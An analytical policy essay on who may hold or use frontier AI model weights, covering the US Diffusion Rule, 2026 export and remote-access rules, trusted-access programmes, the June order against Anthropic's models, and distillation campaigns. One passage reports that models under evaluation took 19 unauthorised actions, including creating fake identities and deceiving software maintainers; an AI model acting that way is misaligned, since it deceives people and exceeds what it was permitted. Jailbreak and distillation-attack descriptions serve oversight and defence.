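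Governments can also share control of a model without each having a copy. They could keep one protected copy and require three of five governments to approve any new copy, any fine-tuning and any removal of safeguards, just as a single holder can require several signatures. In the illustrative figures, the chance of theft would stay at 3%, and the chance that factions captured three of the five governments would be 0.1%. The five governments might be slow to agree in an emergency, and they could not stop outsiders from developing their own models. The 0.1% figure holds only if the country with the data centre can't send in soldiers and use the machines. If it can, the other four governments' votes would do little to restrain it, and the chance of capture returns to that country's own 5%.

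## Deciding which countries may host weights

Every copy of the weights is in some country, and that country's government can send police into the building, give the staff orders or cut the power. A regulator therefore has to judge the country as well as the holder. The most detailed written test for countries so far is the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, officially the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The US government never enforced it, but the rule addresses most of the questions that any such test raises.

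### The control on closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, keeps a numbered list of goods and technologies that may need a licence. The Diffusion Rule added model weights to the list as ECCN 4E091. The entry covered closed weights trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any fine-tuning. Sending them to any other country required a licence unless an exception applied. BIS extended the control to weights that foreign developers trained abroad on chips covered by US export rules. Using a model through an API still needed no licence.

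BIS intended to refuse most applications from outside a small group of countries. It argued that a terrorist group that obtained a model's weights could keep the model's full abilities permanently, and that further copying would be hard to stop after even one diversion.

BIS exempted open weights from the control. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that, for the time being, the benefits to small companies and independent safety researchers outweighed the risks. The control also didn't apply to a company that fine-tuned an open model and kept the result private, if the extra training stayed below a set limit.

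A closed model was also exempt if its training took less computing power than a developer would need to match the best open model on common benchmarks. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence. The exemption took account of marginal risk, since a thief has little reason to steal a model worse than one anyone can download. But the comparison used average benchmark scores, so a closed model with ordinary scores overall and unusual skill in biology could have escaped the control.

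### The three groups of countries

The first group consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said that these governments had acted to prevent diversion (the passing of exports to forbidden users) and that their firms were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. BIS published no scores, so an excluded country could not tell which criteria it had failed to meet. The list included only ten of the EU's 27 members, among them neutral Ireland but not Poland, a NATO ally.

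The second group was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. All other countries formed the third group.

For weights, where the holder was headquartered mattered more than where the data centre was. A firm based in a listed country could store controlled weights without a licence anywhere outside the embargoed group, provided the site met BIS's security conditions. A firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent elsewhere needed a licence even for a data centre in France, and BIS would by default refuse it. Microsoft could therefore have stored controlled weights in Brazil, but a Brazilian company would have struggled to get permission to store them there or in France.

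Nationality mattered less, since permanent employees of firms from listed countries could work with the weights whatever their citizenship. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, by contrast, was directed at foreign nationals.

### Conditions on the country and on the operator

BIS also ran a scheme for approving data centres to receive large numbers of advanced chips. Firms from listed countries could get one approval for sites in many countries, while other firms needed a separate approval for each country. The security conditions in the weights control came from this scheme.

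| Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Site outside the embargoed group | Country |
| Government acts against diversion | Country |
| Agreement between the host government and the United States, for single-country approvals | Country |
| Headquarters and ultimate parent in a listed country | Operator, judged by its home country |
| No ownership, control or influence from an embargoed country | Operator |
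| Secure buildings, networks and staff | Operator |
| No support for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other abuses | Operator |

Most of the detail concerned the operator. It had to report investments from embargoed countries, except very small stakes in a publicly traded company, and BIS would consider its finances and its leaders' foreign ties. It had to keep controlled weights on machines that no other organisation used. An outside assessor had to certify the site each year against the strictest level of FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services. Guards or an alarm system had to cover the site at all hours. The operator had to vet everyone with unescorted access and turn away anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence service of an embargoed country.

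One condition used the size of the weights file as a defence. The operator had to limit the output of every interface that could reach the weights. An interface fast enough to carry out the whole file within six months had to be a narrow one, such as an API for requests or fine-tuning. For a one-terabyte model, the dividing line is

8 × 10^12 bits / 1.58 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 0.5 megabits per second

Ten interfaces just below that speed could leak the file in about 18 days, and the rule set no overall limit. For SL4, RAND suggests a cap of 5% of the file per year across all connections. On this point, at least, BIS's conditions were much weaker than what RAND thinks is necessary to defend against a state.

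The approval scheme also limited how much computing power a company could move abroad. A company from a listed country could put at most 25% of its AI computing power in unlisted countries, and at most 7% in any one unlisted country. An American company had to keep at least half in the United States. The 7% limit restricts how many chips one host government could seize, but the weights can be taken from a single machine.

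The country conditions were much less detailed. BIS did not mention elections, independent courts or the risk of a coup when it gave reasons for its list. It told operators to plan for someone seizing their chips, but a private company can't keep out the host country's police for long. A regulator who reused this test would need to add questions about the host government, including whether the country's courts could stop its intelligence services from taking the weights.

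### How the rule ended

Companies would have had to comply from May 15, 2025, but three days earlier BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators the rule had made 120 nations doubt whether they could rely on the United States for AI. It also reports that the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, which stood to lose sales, warned that some countries would turn to China.

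The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that firms headquartered in embargoed countries still needed licences for advanced chips wherever they operated. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the uncertainty about this requirement to the unfinished repeal.

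The Commerce Department considered a test based partly on money. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft rule, withdrawn in early 2026, that would have sorted buyers by the size of their planned installations. It would have given quick approval to buyers of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and required medium-sized buyers to admit American inspectors. Anyone installing 200,000 or more in one country would have needed security assurances from its government and would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly accepted similar terms, matching each dollar spent at home with one spent in the United States. Such a test favours rich countries, but wealth is weak evidence that a country can protect model weights.

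### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The replacement, which took effect on November 19, 2026, concerns chips. Chinese companies could already rent advanced chips abroad that they could not import. BIS now requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the centre will give companies from Macau or the embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance".

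A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it counts as

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

and 12 million units is about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA relays TechCrunch's estimate of about 750. If they ran at 40% of their usual training speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But the same number of H200s, which count the same, could run 46 copies of Kimi K2 in its smallest recommended set-up. The rule therefore affects companies that want to run or fine-tune models long before they could train a frontier model. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice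 as much without a licence.

BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer between sites. If a data centre starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if the chips arrived years earlier. Centres that already did so have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027.

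Suppliers must find out how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. This gives suppliers a strong reason to ask, but a customer hiding behind a shell company may still pass the check.

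The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to let chips be diverted. BIS can add countries to this list. It judges each application partly by how well the country's own export controls work and how much the country helps with enforcement. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers report monthly.

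WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal power to do all of this. BIS used to say that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations, and it supported a bill to extend its authority, which Congress has not passed.

### What control on weights remains

The November rule deleted ECCN 4E091 and the related control on weights trained abroad, so no entry on the US export list now names the weights of frontier models. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) confirms that these controls are gone, along with the country groups and the approval scheme for data centres.

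Some indirect controls remain. General export rules still cover unpublished technology, so an American developer would usually need a licence to send closed weights to a company on the Entity List, the government's blacklist. The Commerce Department can also give orders to a single company, as it did to Anthropic in June. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the remote-access rule applies when someone uses rented chips to train or supply a model for a company from an embargoed country, which may stop some weights from reaching China.

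None of these is a test of where a developer may store its weights. A Brazilian firm would need a licence for the chips, but no special rule would stop an American developer from sending it the weights. For American models, the choice of host country now depends mostly on chip export rules and the developer's own judgement.

### Date, alliance and conduct

Governments have also had to decide which states may hold nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. China had tested in 1964 and was in the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution by the deadline, so the treaty didn't select states for stability or restraint.

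India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later barred most nuclear trade with India. The group made an exception in 2008, after India promised to separate its civilian programme from its military one, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under international inspection, continue its halt on testing and keep enrichment technology from states that lacked it. Under US law, American nuclear cooperation would end if India tested again.

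A test based on a cut-off date favours the countries that acquired weights first. Once the date has passed, the test is hard to cheat and gives latecomers no reason to hurry. But announcing a future cut-off would encourage countries to acquire copies before it. Countries that qualify also keep their status however they behave afterwards, as Russia remained a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty after it invaded Ukraine.

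A test by alliance rewards political loyalty. It is quick to apply, and allies are more likely to share intelligence and prosecute thieves. But it is a weak guide to security. Abdul Qadeer Khan got his centrifuge designs in the Netherlands, a country BIS later put on its list. An alliance test also gives a careful country outside the group little reason to improve. Under the Diffusion Rule, a government in the third group could get its chip allowance doubled by giving assurances, but this did not let its firms hold controlled weights.

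In principle, a test by conduct is the best of the three because it rewards behaviour that a country can change. India's exemption shows how hard the test is to apply fairly. Supporters said that India, unlike Pakistan, had not spread its weapons technology. But India was also a large market and a counterweight to China, and when Pakistan asked for similar treatment, the United States refused. Other states could conclude that a country can build weapons outside the treaty and eventually win an exemption if it is important enough.

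Conduct is also harder to check with weights than with reactors, because inspectors can account for uranium but can't show that a government has no hidden copy of a file. A conduct test for hosting weights should therefore rely on what a regulator can observe, such as whether a government prosecutes people who steal trade secrets, admits inspectors, obeys its own courts and has honoured earlier export agreements. Being an ally could still count as evidence of cooperation, provided that countries outside the alliance could qualify by other means.

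### The sovereignty argument

A country that relies on weights held by a foreign operator can lose access if the operator withdraws the service or the operator's government orders it to, as happened in June 2026. A ministry that had built its work around one of the withdrawn models would have had no time to prepare a replacement. The operator's government can also threaten to cut off access during an unrelated dispute, so dependence exposes a country to pressure even if the service never stops.

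Friendly relations with a country only partly protect the weights it hosts. The European Commission objected that the Diffusion Rule would have reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status, according to ABC News, and 17 EU member states were outside the first group. The Commission said EU countries should be able to buy American chips without limits because these countries were an economic opportunity, not a security risk. That claim is too broad, since the 27 members differ in how well they guard technology.

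A copy of the weights would keep essential services running after a cut-off but would not make the country independent. The chips would probably still be subject to American export rules, which can now require a new licence after delivery. The country would also have to get the next model from somewhere. The argument for holding a copy is strongest for a state that needs frontier abilities for its own defence, since most other users could use an older open model instead.

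Security, however, is a reason to keep the number of hosting countries small. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that sending weights abroad adds some risk of theft, even if the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with good export controls. Each new country adds local staff, suppliers and officials who could reach the machines. People can use a model that runs in another country, so accepting this added risk often gains few users. BIS accepted that American developers might need some foreign sites to serve customers well, which is a reason to allow a modest number.

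The two sides disagree mainly about whether it is worse for countries to lose access to a model or for its weights to be stolen. A cut-off hurts the countries that depend on the model but can be reversed, while a theft is irreversible and can harm everyone. That favours letting only a few countries host models above the dangerous capability levels. Because this makes those governments more powerful, they owe the others something in return, such as a treaty commitment to give a year's notice before ending a service. A government can still break a treaty, but doing so has more serious consequences for it than cancelling a contract.

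### Hosting weights without controlling them

A country can get part of what it wants without holding the weights. In the simplest arrangement, a foreign company runs a data centre in the country. The country's data can then stay under local law, and the government gains some bargaining power because it can shut the site down. But the foreign company can still switch the model off, so the country has no protection from a cut-off.

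The owner of the weights also needs protection from the host. Estonia keeps backups of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, and under a 2017 agreement Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of it without permission. This "data embassy" depends on Luxembourg keeping its word. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's revolutionary leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, then endorsed the takeover. The occupiers pieced together secret documents that the staff had shredded. Similar immunity for a data centre holding model weights would also prevent the host from inspecting how the foreign company used the model.

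Technical barriers depend less on trust. France's Georges Besse II plant enriches uranium in centrifuges based on designs from Urenco, the company whose secrets Khan took. The supplier delivers the centrifuges as a "black box", so the French operator can run them but cannot access the technology inside. The AI equivalent would be the sealed device that RAND recommended developing, which could answer requests but never output the weights.

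The host, the developer's government and a third country could each hold one share of the decryption key, with any two shares enough to start the model. The host could not run the model alone, and the developer's government could not cut off the host unless the third country agreed. Both would have to trust the third country, which would in effect settle any dispute between them. The arrangement would require a device that prevents the host from copying the decrypted weights, because on ordinary chips the host could copy them the first time the model ran.

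## How companies and the US government chose trusted users in 2026

Most organisations that wanted the strongest models in 2026 needed only an account on the developer's machines, not a sealed copy of the weights in their own country. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government had to decide who should get an account. Their decisions amount to a large but untidy trial of selecting users without giving anyone the weights.

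### How Anthropic and OpenAI chose

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which let 11 partners use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and it offered up to $100 million in free use. Members were to use the model for defence and share what they learned.

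Choosing members by the software they maintain makes sense for a head start, because fixing one flaw in a popular program protects everyone who installs the update. But Anthropic chose the members itself, and four of them, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, had invested in the company or agreed to. All four maintain software that millions of people depend on, so the overlap between investors and members doesn't prove favouritism, but it does give outsiders a reason to ask how Anthropic compared candidates.

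OpenAI let more people apply through its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, which began in February. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could request access for whole teams, to get fewer refusals on security work. OpenAI also planned to open GPT-6 Astra's restricted cyber abilities to more users through its Daybreak programme. Open applications are fairer to a small security firm than a list of invited partners, but an identity check doesn't reveal what an applicant intends to do.

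Anthropic therefore also monitors the users it admits. In June it began keeping all prompts and answers from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days to look for attacks, and customers objected. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* describes the compromise that Anthropic introduced in November. Business customers must still keep the records for 30 days, but they can store them on their own cloud services and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the records. If it finds signs of an attack, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer can read the records that triggered the alert. This protects customers' secrets, but it also warns a dishonest customer that its activity has been flagged, and Anthropic has to decide what to do without seeing the evidence.

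Well-chosen users can still have accidents. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its July evaluations, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The actions came from a few connected behaviours, such as creating fake identities on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and deceiving people who maintain software. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off key cyber safeguards. Few users have better credentials than the institute, so admission to a trusted programme shouldn't exempt anyone from containment rules.

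### The executive order and the shutdown

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, in which he ordered security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. According to California Insider, the developer and the government would together choose "trusted partners" to receive the model before the public, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

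The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one unless an existing or new statute allowed it. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* views the order more favourably, arguing that a government test that shows when a model has become dangerous would be a sound basis for a later mandatory system.

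Within two weeks the government had restricted two models by other means. An Amazon researcher had reported a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, in Anthropic's new Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with more safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

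On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a notice that a single company needs a licence for a named export. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. The requirement did not cover US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

Anthropic said it could not identify its foreign users at short notice, according to the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. An ordinary account records an email address and a means of payment, neither of which proves citizenship, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export law to block Fable for Americans too. That motive would explain why they chose such a broad category of people, but the letter itself doesn't establish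 it.

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and he exempted the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, which returned on July 1 after the government withdrew its order.

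OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day as the second letter, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The company also said that such a process should not become the long-term default (RANE, 2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

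### The unpublished framework

Officials showed the finished framework to leading AI companies on August 4 but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. These restrictions are useful because a developer's staff can otherwise use a dangerous model for months before anyone outside tests it.

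The framework reportedly excludes open models and rules out any reading that would restrict them after release. Ruling out later restrictions makes sense, since nobody can recall published weights. Excluding open models from pre-release review is harder to defend, because review is most valuable when a release is irreversible. An American developer could publish the weights of a dangerous model without any review. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that officials told companies they might add open models later. Some developers of open models want to be included because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

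The figure of about 100 approved organisations appears to come from the June exemption. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions would get Mythos 5. In August, De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) still put the number at roughly 100 and noted that no eligibility criteria had been published. Both accounts describe the summer, and the number is a poor guide to who has access now. Once the government had withdrawn the June order, organisations no longer needed the exemption to use Mythos 5, even if officials continued to influence the choice informally.

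The rules for choosing users do not appear to have become clearer since October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote on October 13 that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes a December 3 meeting that set deadlines for the White House accord signed in September, but none of them concerns who may use a model. The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of December and have board committees review their compliance by January 31, 2027.

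Congress may change the process. Democrats won both houses in November, and Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she first sponsored with a Republican (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The original bill would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. Trahan argues that a civilian agency's decisions would be easier to see and question than those of the national security agencies.

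### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The June order depended on an unsettled point of law. The Commerce Department could require a licence only if using Fable 5 from abroad counted as an export, or as one of the related transfers its regulations cover, but the weights stay on the server when someone in Toronto sends the model a question and receives an answer.

Under the regulations, sending a controlled item out of the country is an export. So is the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export and counts as an export to that person's home country. If a firm in Boston shows a French engineer the source code of a controlled program, it has exported the code to France. Giving the engineer only the object code, the form of the program that a computer runs, is not a deemed export.

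Harvard Law Review applies this release test to Fable. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology. Seeing an item briefly may not count as a release, and potential access alone does not. Fable's answers do not reveal its weights or code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had also advised companies that using software in the cloud is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that those three opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter arrived.

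The government could reply that distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers, turns access into a transfer. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. But engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, and the rules still don't treat giving someone object code as a deemed export. The distillation argument is more persuasive for a customer who sends millions of questions than for one who sends a few. It would support limits on volume and checks for linked accounts, which would not affect most foreign users.

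Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop something already under export control. The user would certainly have received the answer. This theory could apply to working attack code, for example. But the June letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help to develop.

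The letter cited a rule about military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the concern reasonable, given the models' reported ability to attack software, but finds no precedent for using such a rule against every foreign person. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That law may help the government argue that it can control the model, but it doesn't settle whether using a hosted model counts as exporting it.

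The order had a firmer basis where it concerned the weights themselves. According to Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release, so an order could more easily restrict foreign employees who work with them directly. Yet the second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, so the government gave up one of the most defensible parts of its order before it gave up the weakest, the restriction on Fable's ordinary users.

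The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to items under its control. The House passed the bill in January, but the Senate had not done so by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that physical export controls do not apply to remote access, as The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports. This suggests that the department lacks the power today, although Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

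The November rule on foreign data centres leaves the question open for models, which the notice from BIS (2026) does not mention.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23 because the shutdown had cut off its developers in Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order and argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. The suit might have settled whether access is an export, but Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reports that Legion withdrew it in July without a ruling on that question, after the government had ended the restriction.

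Under the rules as they stood in June, the critics have the better argument about ordinary users. The government could still win a future case if a court gave great weight to national security or the dangers of distillation. A new statute would be a safer basis for the next restriction.

### How well the government chose

The government had a serious case for acting, because it had a report that the safeguards on a powerful model could fail and Anthropic had not agreed to wait. An is-informed letter is one of the few tools that works within hours. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, concedes the action may have been legitimate.

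Nationality was still a poor proxy for risk. Suppose a model has 200 million foreign users, of whom one in 100,000 is an attacker, and 100 million American users, of whom one in 200,000 is. A perfectly enforced ban on foreigners would exclude 2,000 of the 2,500 attackers, but also almost 100,000 honest people for each attacker excluded. If half the foreign attackers used American accounts, the ban would stop only 40% of all attackers. Honest foreigners would be less likely to evade the ban, so it would exclude a larger share of them than of the foreign attackers.

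These numbers are only illustrative, but the real order had the same weakness. It treated a Canadian lawyer's software developer like a Russian intelligence officer and imposed no restriction on an American criminal. A ban on users connected to the listed countries would have fitted the cited rule better. The second letter improved on the order by admitting whole organisations, including their foreign staff. An organisation can check its employees and answer for what they do, whereas a passport is little evidence that anyone has done either.

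The government gave little explanation. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the first letter gave no details of the danger and that officials described the jailbreak only verbally. The government could have told Anthropic in writing which ability worried it and what would end the restriction, though publishing a working jailbreak would have been reckless. De Mooy points out that export rules long stated what strength of encryption required a licence, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

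The government's silence about its reasons also made it harder to rule out bad motives. In her August ruling against the Pentagon, Judge Rita Lin attributed its actions to "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*), though that case involved a different department and law from the June affair. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon, which is evidence against simple revenge in the June affair. But OpenAI received its request before launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

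A refused applicant had little chance to object. Anthropic could negotiate or apply for a licence, and it got Fable back in 19 days. An organisation missing from the annex could not argue that it met the criteria, because none were published. The courts offer limited help because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from the usual statutory procedure for challenging a federal agency. A challenger has to argue, as Legion did, that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. De Mooy proposes a written explanation and an appeal to a different authority. The proposal would also let a developer release its model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it.

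The Center for American Progress says that without such protections, a president could, for example, secretly let his own party's national committee use the latest models before an election and exclude the other party's. There is no evidence that this happened in 2026, but outsiders cannot check when the list is unpublished.

It is uncertain whether the order reduced the stated danger. It did stop people from using that jailbreak on Fable while Fable was offline. But Anthropic says the technique found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. If so, the jailbreak added almost no risk, because an attacker could have used another model instead. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, and the government has not released the evidence outsiders would need to judge the claim.

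There was another possible benefit. The official quoted by Axios wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Time is valuable if defenders use it well. If they repair 5% of the remaining flaws each day, the share left after t days is

0.95ᵗ

which is about 77% after five days and 49% after 14. The June order used this time badly, because it took Mythos 5 away from defenders as well. Trusted partners got it back on June 26, only five days before Fable returned to the public. They may have used the older Mythos Preview in the meantime, since the order did not name it. GPT-5.6's partners had about two weeks with the model before its wider release, and no existing customer lost a service.

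Asking a developer to stage a release does less damage than recalling a model afterwards, and it gives defenders a better head start. But the developer can refuse, as Anthropic apparently did in June. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary order had become an involuntary licensing system in practice. After June 12, every developer that received such a request knew what the government might do in response to a refusal.

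## How copying limits what any criteria can do

Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government could choose only among users who needed their permission. An actor that would fail every test may get the same capability without permission by downloading published weights, stealing restricted ones, training a model on a restricted model's answers, or developing a comparable model itself. Deciding who may hold the weights keeps the capability from such an actor only until one of these methods works.

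### Four ways around a refusal

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a complete copy. A regulator knows about the release because the developer announces it, but can't find out who kept a copy. A restriction on one company's models can also become less effective when a rival publishes its own. According to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 just after the Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and advertised that any business could run it on its own hardware. GLM-5.2 was weaker than the models Anthropic had withdrawn, but it couldn't be withdrawn once its weights were public.

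A thief also gets a complete copy, but stronger defences make the theft more expensive. The holder may not notice it for years.

In distillation, the actor never gets the file. It sends requests to the restricted model (the teacher) and trains its own model (the student) to reproduce the answers. If the teacher answers request x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student to reduce

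L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a richer method in 2015, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Commercial services don't reveal enough for that, so an outsider usually has to learn from the text alone.

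The result is a partial copy, and it gets worse as the student gets smaller. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares students of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. About 4 billion tokens of answers can be enough to distil R1, so obtaining the answers costs little compared with training a frontier model from scratch. The teacher's developer can sometimes detect the requests, but it can't see the training that follows.

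Independent development involves no copying, so the original developer has nothing to detect. A government can look for large data centres and chip purchases, but it can't easily tell what a data centre is being used to train. Independent development is the most expensive route, although later developers pay less than the first. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1, an earlier reasoning model from OpenAI. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information.

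Money still matters. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI analysis, doubts that better methods can make up for a tenfold disadvantage, because richer developers can copy those methods too. For now, this route is open to states and large companies but not to criminal gangs.

### Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese firms

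On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the firms got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Accounts across all three campaigns averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so a simple per-account limit would have done little to stop them.

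Because individual requests looked harmless, Anthropic searched for tens of thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts, all aimed at a narrow ability such as coding or using tools. It then used IP addresses and request data to identify the firms, and says some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

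None of the three firms had responded publicly or answered press enquiries when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic competes with all three and used the accusation to argue for chip export controls. The detail in its account makes the campaigns plausible, but outsiders can't verify who ran them because Anthropic hasn't published the records behind its attribution.

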